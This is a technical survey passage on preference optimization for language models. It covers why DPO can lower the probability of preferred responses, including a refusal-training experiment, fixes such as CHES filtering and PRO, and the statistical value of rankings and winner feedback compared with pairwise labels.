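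Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. Adding the same number to both log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine their level. Further training doesn't reverse a fall in that level either, because DPO's update on a pair approaches zero as the margin grows. The update's strength is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.047 at a margin of 3.

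Lowering the dispreferred response's probability can also reduce the loss further than raising the preferred response's probability. Doubling the preferred response's probability raises the margin as much as halving the dispreferred response's, but a preferred response at 50% can double only once, while the dispreferred response's probability can halve indefinitely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that driving the dispreferred response's probability towards zero can minimise the loss whatever happens to the preferred response. If both lose probability, other responses must gain it, and the paper's experiments show a shift towards responses unlike those in the data.

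A positive margin can also be too small to reverse the reference policy's ranking, as in the earlier example of responses A and C. In Im and Li's theorem, no margin exceeds log 3 when training stops, so training changes the odds between two responses by a factor of at most 3^(1/β), or about 59,000 for β = 0.1.

### Where the probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for runs in which the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, but they call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

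They produced the catastrophic kind with a single training prompt and one-token answers. After ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt and recorded the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Notable gains among tokens with a different meaning |
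|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | None; variants of "yes" gained |

The result comes from the geometry of the model's last layer. Conflicting examples and limited model capacity cannot explain it, because the training uses one prompt and single-token responses. The model summarises the text so far in a hidden vector and scores each token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. To raise the odds of "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. This also raises the score of any other token whose vector points that way.

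A small example with invented vectors shows the effect. The first coordinate stands for agreement and the second for emphasis, and only the hidden vector changes.

| Token | Vector | Inner product with (No − Never) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | 85% | 24% |
| Never | (−1.5, 1) | −1.75 | 10% | 0.02% |
| Yes | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 5% | 76% |

The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.5, −1). "Never" expresses more disagreement than "No", so moving from "Never" towards "No" also means moving towards agreement. A step of 4 in that direction raises the odds of "No" over "Never" from 8.5 to about 1,260, as DPO is meant to do, but the model now mostly answers "Yes".

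Razin and colleagues prove a version of this in which the token vectors change too. The preferred token tends to lose more probability when its vector is more closely aligned with that of the dispreferred token, and when likely alternatives are aligned with the difference between the two. For longer responses, the hidden vectors matter as well. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden vectors along the preferred response and H⁻ the sum along the dispreferred one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

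CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − H⁺·H⁺

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. The score simplifies the theory by setting to 1 a collection of coefficients that can vary between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues tested it by sorting the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and training on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the range. The higher a set's scores, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, while in the lowest-scoring set it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the effect.

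### More pairs, worse refusals

In a safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, likelihood displacement weakened the refusal behavior that training was meant to strengthen. They started with two models that already refused most unsafe prompts and had each model write two responses to every prompt. A judge model marked refusals as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another.

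After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts, so memorisation alone does not explain this failure. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, also lowered the rate.

Razin and colleagues then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. A pair of nearly identical responses can do harm in DPO, whereas in the theory of reward estimation it only adds little information. The number of pairs alone is therefore a poor measure of a dataset's value.

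This experiment was a demanding case because it had many near-duplicate pairs and a clear-cut way for the model to go wrong. DPO often improves general instruction following, so Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is frequently harmless there.

### Changing the loss

Filtering changes the data. A common alternative is to add a term to the loss that rewards the preferred response for its own probability:

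DPO loss − α · log π(y | x)

where y is the preferred response and α sets the weight of the new term. In the worked example with β = 0.1, the fall from −100 to −120 would now cost 20α. In the refusal experiment this term prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. The term also has a cost that Guo and colleagues point out: it adds ordinary imitation of the preferred responses to an objective that was meant to reflect only preferences.

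Guo and colleagues' own repair starts from an exact rewriting of the DPO loss. With unlimited data, its gradient is the same as that of

−β · average of s(y) log π(y | x) + regulariser

Here s(y) is the chance that labellers prefer y to a random response, minus ½. The first term raises the probability of responses that usually win and lowers that of responses that usually lose. The regulariser averages over pairs of responses and penalises nonzero learned margins. It doesn't use the labels, so it can include responses that nobody has judged. Standard DPO in effect computes it only on the labelled pairs, so it doesn't constrain the overall level of those responses' probabilities.

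Averaging over every possible text is impractical, so the new method, PRO, groups all unlabelled responses into one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses. This adds almost no computation. Guo and colleagues prove that if an optimum exists and the policy is fully flexible, the ratio π/π₀ equals some constant for the unlabelled responses as a group. The ratio is higher for responses that labellers favour and lower for those they don't.

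This rules out the outcome in the worked example. The ratio π/π₀ must average 1 under the reference policy. When a prompt has one labelled pair, the preferred response has the highest ratio, so its ratio must be above 1 and its probability must rise. In experiments, PRO reduced the fall in probabilities and performed at least as well as DPO. The proof describes the optimum, though, and doesn't establish how many labels a trained policy needs to come close to it.

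### What the push against dispreferred responses contributes

If lowering the probability of dispreferred responses causes these problems, a developer might consider leaving out that part of the update. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* by splitting DPO's update into two equally weighted parts. One part raises the log-probability of the preferred response, and the other lowers that of the dispreferred response.

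They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback and collected each final model's answers to held-out prompts. Then, at earlier checkpoints, they measured whether each part of the update alone would make those answers more likely.

For Pythia on prompts like those in training, the pull towards preferred responses had most of the effect, and the push against dispreferred ones made no clear contribution. On related prompts from a different dataset, the pull at first moved the model towards its final answers while the push worked against this, but later in training the two switched roles. Qwen showed a similar change on the second set of prompts.

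Moving away from the final answers is not necessarily bad, since the answers a run ends with may not be the best ones. Wang and colleagues therefore removed each part during the phase in which it worked against the other, the push early in training and the pull late. Win rates fell in both cases. They conclude that each part restrains the other. A version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the pull to the push achieved higher win rates than standard DPO on the models they tested, including Llama3-8B. So the push is useful, and its best strength depends on the stage of training.

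*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that making the dispreferred response worse brings little further gain once the two are different enough. If so, pairing the best of several responses with the worst helps mainly when a random alternative would be too similar to the best one. This fits the refusal experiment, in which the damage came from pairs of the same type.

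## Ranking several responses at once

A ranking of nine responses orders 36 pairs, but it provides much less information about the reward than 36 separate labels would. This is because each response appears in eight of the pairs, so a labeler who overrates one response can get up to eight pairs wrong at once.

### What a ranking is worth in pairs

Fisher information shows how many separate pairs a ranking can replace. The calculation is simplest when all responses have the same reward and their feature vectors are drawn independently from one distribution with covariance matrix Cov.

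In a pair, each response wins half the time, so the label carries ¼ · xxᵀ of information, where x is the difference between the two feature vectors. Both vectors vary, so the average of xxᵀ is 2 · Cov, and a pair carries ½ · Cov of information on average.

A Plackett-Luce ranking is a series of choices, from the best of all K responses down to the better of the last two. A choice among m responses carries information equal to the covariance of their features, weighted by each response's chance of winning. With equal rewards every chance is 1/m, and this covariance averages (1 − 1/m) · Cov. The factor is below 1 because a few vectors vary less around their own mean than around the mean of the whole distribution. Adding up the choices gives

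(1 − 1/K) + (1 − 1/(K − 1)) + … + (1 − 1/2) = K − H_K

where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. For nine responses H_K is 2.83, so the ranking carries 6.17 · Cov, as much as 12.3 independent pairs.

The same quantity appears in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) for items that each have their own score. The paper's lower bound also explains why the information grows like K and not like the number of pairs. Plackett-Luce rankings arise when a labeler adds independent random noise to each reward and sorts the results. If the labeler reported the noisy values themselves, each value would carry one unit of information about its response's reward, for a total of K units. A ranking contains only the order of those values, so it can't carry more.

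The saving also depends on how the labeler's work is measured. Nine pairs and two rankings of nine both require reading 18 responses, but the two rankings give about as much information as 25 pairs. Per response read, a ranking of nine is therefore 2.7 times as informative as a pair. This ratio approaches 4 as rankings get longer.

For the four sunset responses, which have unequal rewards, n complete rankings give a mean squared error of 2.8/n over the six pairs in large samples, compared with 11.6/n for n labels on randomly chosen pairs. One ranking is therefore as informative as 4.1 labeled pairs, slightly more than the 3.8 for four equally good responses.

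### Full likelihood and rank-breaking

A developer can fit a reward model to rankings in two ways. The full-likelihood method uses the Plackett-Luce probability of each ranking as a whole. Rank-breaking splits each ranking of K responses into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fits them with the Bradley-Terry loss, as if each pair had been labeled separately. OpenAI used rank-breaking for InstructGPT.

Rank-breaking estimates the right reward when the Plackett-Luce model holds, because each pair on its own follows the Bradley-Terry model. But it underestimates the noise because it treats the pairs as independent. When K responses have equal rewards, the noise from all the pairs in their ranking has (K + 1)/3 times the variance it would have if the pairs were independent. Dividing the number of pairs by this factor gives the number of independent pairs the ranking is equivalent to under rank-breaking.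 For nine responses, that is 36 ÷ 3.33 = 10.8 pairs.

| Responses ranked, K | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in independent pairs, full likelihood | Worth in independent pairs, rank-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 15 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| 20 | 190 | 32.8 | 27.1 |

Rank-breaking thus loses 6% of the information at K = 4 and 12% at K = 9, and the loss approaches 25% for very long rankings. Overconfidence is a larger practical danger, because a developer who treated the 36 pairs at K = 9 as independent labels would calculate standard errors that are too small by a factor of √3.33, or about 1.8.

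The finite-sample bounds that Zhu and colleagues prove for the two methods give a very different impression. Leaving out constants and the small extra term for undetermined weights, their bounds on the mean squared error over the pairs in the rankings are

full likelihood: K⁴ · (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)

rank-breaking: (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)

where γ shrinks exponentially with R in both, and faster for the full likelihood. Taken at face value, the first bound implies that replacing pairs with rankings of nine multiplies the number of labels needed by (9/2)⁴, or about 410. The second implies that longer rankings neither help nor hurt. Yet Zhu and colleagues also show that the full likelihood has the smaller variance in large samples, and at equal rewards its squared error is 12.3 times lower with rankings of nine than with pairs.

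An upper bound can get worse while the error itself improves, so there is no contradiction. The factor K⁴ can't describe the difficulty of the problem, because a developer could keep one randomly chosen pair from each ranking, discard the rest, and still have n valid Bradley-Terry labels. Zhu and colleagues say their bound is probably loose in K. They treat K as a small constant because people struggle to compare more than a handful of items, and the bound is good enough in that case. It is misleading only when used to choose K or to choose between the two methods.

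Their simulation agrees with the large-sample theory. They drew three-dimensional features and weights at random and fitted both estimators to between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine items. Both estimators' errors fell as the number of rankings grew. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and the gap was wider for rankings of nine items.

With short rankings, the difference between the full likelihood and rank-breaking may be too small to notice in a trained policy. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had a vision-language model rank images of a simulated robot arm by how far each task had progressed. They fitted rewards to the same kind of rankings by both methods and used the rewards to train the robot. Across three tasks and rankings of three, four or five images, none of the nine comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple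 testing. At K = 4, success rates on the three tasks were 86%, 48% and 41% with the full likelihood and 84%, 52% and 45% with rank-breaking. With five training runs per condition, the experiment was unlikely to detect the 4% to 8% information loss that the calculation above predicts for rankings of this length.

Computation is sometimes a stronger reason to choose rank-breaking. The likelihood of a complete ranking is easy to calculate, but the probability of a label that fixes only part of the order can be a sum over every complete ranking consistent with it. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, note that the computation needed for maximum likelihood can then grow faster than exponentially with the size of the problem. They analyse how to weight the pairs so that rank-breaking remains accurate.

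### Ranking a large collection a few items at a time

Suppose there are d items with separate scores, and each of n labelers ranks K of them, chosen at random. Hajek and colleagues show that the total squared error over all d scores is at least of order

d² / (nK)

for every estimator. They prove this lower bound by imagining the labelers' noisy values as visible, so it holds for other noise distributions too. The full likelihood and rank-breaking both come within a factor of log d of it.

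Labelers read nK responses in total. To bring the average squared error per item close to zero, nK must grow faster than d, and growing faster than d log d is enough. Increasing K from 2 to 10 therefore cuts the number of rankings needed by roughly a factor of five, or more if longer rankings provide more information per response.

Splitting rankings reaches the same rate even when the split discards comparisons. A developer can split a ranking of ten responses into five pairs that share no responses, and under the Plackett-Luce model these pairs are exactly independent. Hajek and colleagues used a simulation with 1,024 items to measure how much splitting increases the error. They generated between 16 and 128 rankings of all the items, split each into separate groups of a given size, and fitted the scores by maximum likelihood. Going from complete rankings down to pairs raised the squared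 error about fourfold when all items were equally good, as the Fisher information predicts, and about sixfold when the scores ranged from −2 to 2.

The simulation also suggests that the upper bounds exaggerate the effect of large reward gaps. For the full likelihood, the bound on the squared error contains exp(4R), which is about 9 million for scores between −2 and 2. The measured error was far less sensitive to the range of scores.

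The other extreme is to rank the whole collection every time. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, ask how many such rankings a learner needs to put K items in order, allowing mistakes only between items whose rewards differ by less than ε. Their method needs at most about

(V/ε²) · log(K/δ)

rankings, where V is an upper limit on the variance of the labelers' noise, and constants and a smaller logarithm are left out. It uses rank-breaking to estimate each pair's win rate. Because every ranking contains every pair, the 45 pairs among ten items need hardly more rankings than one pair would. For small ε, any method needs at least a constant times (V/ε²) · log(1/δ) rankings on some problem.

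This agrees with Hajek and colleagues. When K equals d, their total error is of order d/n, so the error per item depends on the number of rankings, not the number of items. Alovisetti and colleagues add that the result doesn't rely on the exact shape of Plackett-Luce noise. Their theorem covers normal, logistic and other log-concave noise, and the learning algorithm doesn't need the noise distribution as an input. Winner feedback requires much more data because it provides little information about the order of items that rarely win.

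### Choosing which responses to rank

For language models, rewards share features across prompts, and a developer may have many candidate responses for each prompt. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) point out that earlier guarantees in this setting did not improve with K, the number of responses ranked at once. The error bound from Zhu and colleagues grew as K², and the bound for the optimal-design method covered earlier grew as K³. Lee, Yi and Oh's algorithm, M-AUPO, is the first with a guarantee that improves as labelers rank more responses.

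M-AUPO assigns every candidate set of m responses the value

(1/m) · sum over the pairs in the set of p(1 − p) · u²

Here p is the estimated chance that one response in the pair beats the other, and u is the same uncertainty that APO uses, √[xᵀH⁻¹x], where H is again the information from earlier rounds. A pair counts heavily if past data cover it poorly and its outcome is hard to predict.

Each round of the rank-breaking version has four steps:

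1. A prompt arrives at random, and the algorithm finds the pair of responses with the highest value.
2. It adds the response that raises the value of the set most, and repeats this until the set has K members or every addition would lower the value.
3. A labeler ranks the set.
4. The algorithm splits the ranking into pairs, makes one small update to the weights for each pair, and adds the new information to H.

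After T rounds, the final policy picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. The algorithm adds responses one at a time, so it doesn't have to search through every possible set. The compute per update also stays low, because the algorithm never refits the reward to all past data.

Dividing by m stops the algorithm from adding responses just to increase the number of pairs. If all candidates seem equally good, an extra response never lowers the value, so the algorithm fills the set. It may stop early when the remaining candidates are so much better or worse than the chosen ones that their ranks are predictable.

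If every set contains K responses, the average reward that the final policy loses is at most of order

d/√(KT) + d² · exp(3R)/T

ignoring logarithms. The first term dominates when T is large enough. Doubling K then halves the number of rankings needed for a given loss. A version that uses the full likelihood has the same first term, but its second term is K⁴ times larger.

Lee and colleagues also prove that every method has a loss of at least a constant times d/(K√T) on some problem. They describe the two bounds as matching when all sets have size K, but the formulas differ by a factor of √K. For K = 9, the gap is a factor of 3 in the loss, or 9 in the number of rankings. The upper bound probably has the right dependence on K. If K responses can't supply more than K units of information, the error can't fall faster than 1/√K with any algorithm.

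### How the exponential factor leaves the main term

The proof removes exp(R) from the first term by sorting the rounds into two groups. The algorithm itself runs the same way throughout.

A round belongs to the warm-up group if past data leave the gap between some pair of candidate responses very uncertain. The number of such rounds is limited, because each one adds information where it was lacking. But when reward gaps are large, each label may add exponentially little information, so the number of warm-up rounds may be exponential in R. This number hardly grows with T, so averaging over all T rounds gives the second term, which falls as 1/T.

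In the remaining rounds, the estimate is accurate enough that the final policy's choice is at most 1 worse in reward than the best response. At a gap of 1 or less, p(1 − p) is at least 0.197 however large R is, so comparing these two responses would be informative. The algorithm doesn't know which response is best and may not show the labeler that pair, but its selection rule guarantees that the set it shows has at least as high a value. It therefore gathers information as fast as is needed to separate the best response from the chosen one, and no exponential factor appears.

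However, ignoring constants, the second term is larger than the first until T reaches d² · K · exp(6R). With only five features, sets of five responses and R = 2, that is about 20 million rankings. SE-POPO, covered earlier, has a factor of R⁷ instead of an exponential one, but it works only with pairs.

In experiments, larger sets helped long before that point. Lee and colleagues simulated 100 prompts with 100 candidate responses each and five features, and ran M-AUPO for 200 rounds. The lost reward fell as they raised K from 2 to 10. At K = 5, it was 0.02 with rank-breaking and 0.04 with the full likelihood, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for the best of three other methods. Rank-breaking did better partly because it allows the value of a set to be calculated exactly, while the full-likelihood version has to approximate an average over possible rankings.

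The experiments also used 5,000 prompts from each of two real datasets, with 2,048 features taken from a small language model. The loss again fell as K rose, this time from 2 to 7. At K = 3 on Nectar, M-AUPO's rescaled loss was 0.17 after 20,000 rounds, compared with 0.21 for the closest alternatives. An existing reward model, rather than human labelers, generated the rankings. The experiments therefore show that the method uses rankings well when they follow the ranking model it assumes, but they can't show that a person's ranking of seven responses contains as much information as that model assumes.

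### Copies of the same response

These gains depend on an assumption that fails when one response duplicates another. Suppose responses A and B are equally good, so each wins half the time. If the labeler instead sees A, B and an exact copy of A, the Plackett-Luce model gives each a 1/3 chance of being ranked best, so B's chance falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But the copy adds nothing new, so a sensible labeler would still choose B half the time and split the other half between the two identical texts.

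The error arises because the model adds independent noise to each response, which gives A two chances at a high score. But a labeler who overrates A will overrate its copy just as much. Alovisetti and colleagues allow many shapes of noise, but they also assume it is independent across responses, so their theorem has the same weakness.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows an extreme use of this assumption. Its algorithm compares the same two items repeatedly to estimate the gap between them. If a labeler can rank K items, the algorithm can submit K/2 copies of each item, pair each copy of one with a copy of the other, and get K/2 independent comparisons from one ranking. This reduces the number of queries in the paper's theorem by a factor of order K, up to the point where one ranking supplies all the comparisons a pair needs.

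For example, suppose the learner wants to know whether sunset response A or C is better. A single label is wrong 27% of the time. Under the model, ranking five copies of each gives five independent votes, and their majority would be wrong only 12% of the time. A real labeler would notice that there are only two different texts and put all five copies of one above all five copies of the other, so the ranking would amount to one vote and still be wrong 27% of the time. Wang and colleagues say a person is unlikely to rank the copies independently, and warn that the benefit of batching "might be an artifact of the PL model".

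M-AUPO's selection rule can have the same problem. If the best pair is A and B, adding a copy of A raises the value of the set by a third, because the copy forms a second uncertain pair with B. Adding a copy of B as well brings the value to twice the original. If the candidates include near-duplicates, the algorithm could fill its set with them and count the repeated judgments as new information. A developer can remove exact copies beforehand, but paraphrases are harder to catch.

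Exact copies are rare in training data, but similar responses are common, especially when one language model writes them all. The sunset responses A and B contain the same explanation at different lengths. A labeler who wrongly doubts that explanation will mark both down, so comparing each with C gives less information than two independent labels would. But the shared doubt cancels when the labeler compares A with B, which can make that comparison more reliable than the model predicts. The figure of 12 pairs for a ranking of nine could therefore be too high for some reward gaps and too low for others.

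The robot experiment by Katkuri and colleagues is a rough check on the Plackett-Luce model, since its rankings came from an AI model and not from a formula. Under Plackett-Luce, four rankings of five images per training round should have been worth about 22 pairs. Averaged over the three tasks, they led to a success rate of 54%, compared with 55% for four single pairs. This is weak evidence against Plackett-Luce, because results varied widely between runs and success at a task depends on more than the number of labels. Still, the predicted saving did not appear in the only experiment here whose rankings didn't come from a known reward.

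## One preferred response against many dispreferred ones

Ordering nine responses is slow, so a developer may instead collect winner feedback, where the labeler picks one preferred response over k dispreferred ones. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the extra dispreferred responses add information, but when all the responses are about equally good, they can at most halve the number of labels needed compared with pairs.

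### A loss for one winner

To train a policy on such labels, developers take the first fraction of the Plackett-Luce product and use β log(π/π₀) as the reward, as in DPO. Let mᵢ be the learned margin of the preferred response over dispreferred response i. The loss for one label is

log[1 + exp(−m₁) + … + exp(−m_k)]

With k = 1 this is the ordinary DPO loss. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, apply it to models that read images, and work out how the update divides among the dispreferred items. Item i gets the weight

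exp(−mᵢ) / [1 + exp(−m₁) + … + exp(−m_k)]

At the start of training, every margin is 0. With three dispreferred responses, each gets a weight of ¼, and the pull on the preferred response is their sum, ¾, compared with ½ in DPO. If the margins reach 3, 1 and 0, the weights become 0.02, 0.15 and 0.41, so training concentrates on the responses that still score close to the preferred one. The loss depends only on margins, so, like DPO, it does not fix the overall level of the probabilities.

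### What one mark is worth

For a linear reward, the Fisher information in a winner label is a sum over all pairs of responses in the set:

Σ pᵢ pⱼ · xᵢⱼ xᵢⱼᵀ

Here pᵢ is the chance that response i wins, and xᵢⱼ is the difference between the features of responses i and j. For two responses, the formula reduces to the usual p(1 − p) · xxᵀ.

A winner label is the first choice in a ranking. When all k + 1 responses have the same reward, each pair has weight 1/(k + 1)², and the label's information is 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1) times the feature covariance Cov, as derived in the previous section. The variance of the best estimate is the inverse of this information, so it is proportional to 1 + 1/k.

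| Dispreferred responses k | Pairs in the set | Weight of each pair | Information, as a share of Cov | Variance factor 1 + 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/9 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 1/16 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 36 | 1/81 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| 99 | 4,950 | 1/10,000 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

Going from one dispreferred response to three cuts the number of labels needed by a third. Adding more can cut the remaining number by at most a quarter. Averaging over many dispreferred responses removes the noise on their side of the comparison, but each label still has only one preferred response. The same factor appears when epidemiologists match each patient with k healthy controls. A full ranking doesn't have this limit on the reduction, because the labeler also orders the dispreferred responses.

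Unequal rewards change the figures only a little in the sunset example. With n marks for the best of the four responses, the mean squared error over the six pairs is 7.4/n in large samples, compared with 11.6/n for n labels on random pairs. One mark therefore reduces the error as much as about 1.6 pair labels, compared with 1.5 under the formula for equal rewards.

A developer can also split each winner label into k pairs, the winner against each loser, and run ordinary DPO on them. At equal rewards this loses no information, because the total noise from each label's pairs is a fixed multiple of that label's noise in the full likelihood. But counting the k pairs as separate labels again leads to overconfidence, because it overstates the information by a factor of (k + 1)/2, which is 2 for three dispreferred responses.

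### Why larger sets bring no gain in order

Aadirupa Saha and Aditya Gopalan prove in two papers that this limit is not specific to maximum likelihood. In both papers, a learner chooses K of d items, each with its own score, and sees the result. It then uses all the results so far to choose the next set.

The goal in the first paper is a single good item. An item qualifies if its chance of beating the best one exceeds ½ − ε, and the learner must find such an item with probability at least 1 − δ. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, prove that with winner feedback every method needs at least a constant times

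(d/ε²) · log(1/δ)

labels on some problem, whatever the size of the sets. Pairs already achieve this order. If the labeler instead ranks the top m items of each set, the lower bound falls by a factor of m, and their algorithms come within logarithmic factors of it.

The second goal is an order for all d items in which no pair is reversed unless the two scores are within ε of each other. A score here is exp(reward), with the best item's set to 1. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, find the same pattern: (d/ε²) · log(d/δ) labels with winner feedback for any K, and m times fewer with the top m ranked. (They prove the lower bound for top-m rankings only for algorithms that treat all items symmetrically.)

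One of their algorithms makes the reason easy to see:

1. It finds a reasonably good item to serve as a pivot.
2. It divides the other d − 1 items into groups of K − 1 and adds the pivot to each group.
3. It collects winner labels on each group and estimates how often each item beats the pivot, using only the labels in which one of those two won.

When all items are equally good, either a given item or the pivot wins 2 times in K, so each group needs a number of labels proportional to K. There are (d − 1)/(K − 1) groups, so the total number of labels is proportional to d · K/(K − 1), where K/(K − 1) is the same 1 + 1/k as before. Moving from pairs to sets of ten divides the number of groups by nine but multiplies the labels needed per group by five, which saves 44% of the labels. The saving never exceeds half, so it doesn't appear in results that ignore constant factors.

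The factor of m for rankings also agrees with the Fisher information. Ranking the top three of nine equally good responses gives Fisher information of 8/9 + 7/8 + 6/7 = 2.62 times Cov, which is 2.9 times as much as naming only the top one.

### Close rivals, bad responses and obvious winners

These lower bounds apply to the hardest problems, in which many items are nearly as good as the best. In easier problems, how much an extra response adds depends on how good the response is.

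If the features are roughly independent of the rewards, which is plausible when there are many features and most barely affect the reward, the information in a winner label is

(1 − Σ pᵢ²) · Cov

The number in brackets is the chance that two independent labelers would pick different winners. The table starts with two equally good responses, where this chance is 0.50, and adds a third.

| Reward of the third response | Information, as a share of Cov |
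|---|---|
| Same as the other two | 0.67 |
| 1 lower | 0.62 |
| 2 lower | 0.56 |
| 5 lower | 0.50 |
| 5 higher | 0.03 |

Adding a close rival increases the value of the label by a third, while adding a very bad response increases it by almost nothing, because that response will predictably lose. Adding an obvious winner reduces the label's value, because it makes the outcome predictable and hides the comparison between the other two responses.

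But extra responses can help a great deal when the preferred one is already far ahead. Suppose its reward is 5 higher than that of every rival. Cov is then 0.013 with one rival, 0.039 with three, and 0.22 with twenty. Each added rival contributes nearly as much as the first because the rivals barely compete with one another. Still, a comparison against twenty such rivals gives less than half the information of one evenly matched pair.

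*From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) proves a matching result for finding the best item. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its algorithm needs a number of labels proportional to Θ/K, where Θ is the sum of the K highest scores. If the best item scores 1 and all others score 0.01, a reward gap of 4.6, then Θ/K is 0.505 for pairs and 0.109 for sets of ten, so the larger sets need 4.6 times fewer labels. If the others score 0.99, Θ/K is 0.995 for pairs and 0.991 for sets of ten, so the larger sets have almost no advantage.

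### Dispreferred responses that cost no labels

A developer can take the preferred response from an expert or a strong model and the dispreferred ones from a weak model, without asking anyone to compare them. Pukdee and colleagues point out that such data always fit the Bradley-Terry model if the developer draws the preferred and dispreferred responses independently. As in their theorem, exp(reward) is then the ratio p₊/p₋, where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the stronger and the weaker source produce the response.

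The same holds for k dispreferred responses. Given a shuffled set with one response from the good generator and k from the bad one, the chance that response i is the good one is proportional to its p₊/p₋, which is exp(reward). So the Plackett-Luce loss is correct for these data, and the factor 1 + 1/k applies when the generators are similar. In that case, even unlimited dispreferred responses can at most halve the number of preferred ones needed. When the generators are very different, the reduction can be larger, as in the example of the twenty bad responses.

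The drawback of this saving is that the reward scores answers by whatever distinguishes the two generators. If the good generator happens to write longer answers, longer answers get higher rewards.

In the 16-item simulation described earlier, Pukdee and colleagues found poor accuracy both when the dispreferred responses were very easy to beat and when they were very hard to beat. They drew these responses with probability proportional to exp(α · reward), with α between −16 and 16 and rewards between −1 and 1. At α = 0, all responses are equally likely to be drawn, while at α = 16, a response is about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one whose reward is 0.5 lower.

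However, the experiment doesn't test a good preferred response against dispreferred ones of different quality, so it doesn't answer the question for ordinary datasets. To keep the true reward fixed, p₊ had to stay proportional to p₋ · exp(reward), so the preferred responses shifted along with the dispreferred ones. At α = −16, both responses in nearly every pair came from the bottom of the list, and at α = 16 both came from the top. Most of the 16 items then hardly ever appeared, while the test covered all pairs equally. The result is a reason to avoid comparing only a narrow band of responses.

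### A theorem about several responses per prompt

In *Multi-Preference Optimization*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) extend the loss to several preferred responses. Their method, MPO, maximises the model's probability that a winner drawn from the whole set belongs to the preferred group. With one preferred response, it reduces to the loss given above. They also prove that "alignment bias" falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of responses per prompt, which sounds like a sample complexity result.

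What the theorem bounds is narrower. Take any measurable attribute of a response, such as its length. The bias is the difference between the attribute's average under the trained model and its average over all acceptable responses. If training uses q preferred and q dispreferred responses per prompt, then

expected bias ≤ σ_max / √q

where σ_max is the largest standard deviation of the attribute among acceptable responses to any prompt. If lengths vary with a standard deviation of 100 words, the bound is 100 words for one preferred response, 50 for four and 25 for sixteen.

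The theorem assumes that this deviation is finite, that the preferred responses are independent draws from the acceptable ones, and that the model can represent the true distribution given enough data. The proof then sets the trained model's average equal to the average over the q preferred responses and applies the usual formula for the standard error of a mean. It doesn't use the dispreferred responses, the preference labels, or the MPO loss, so the same argument would cover plain imitation of the preferred responses.

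The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a developer needs fewer labels. It doesn't bound the error in the reward or the reward that the policy loses, and someone still has to establish that all q responses are acceptable. With a single preferred response, the bound stays at σ_max however many dispreferred ones the developer adds. The theorem also doesn't favour more responses per prompt over more prompts. By the proof's own reasoning, errors on different prompts partly cancel when averaged, so the total number of preferred responses is what matters.

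### Experiments that vary the number

The experiments by Gupta and colleagues are more favourable than their theorem. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model compares answers, rose steadily as they increased the number of responses per prompt from two to eight. MPO trained on 25% of the data also had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO trained on 50%. They conclude that, for a fixed total number of responses, more responses per prompt are better than more prompts.

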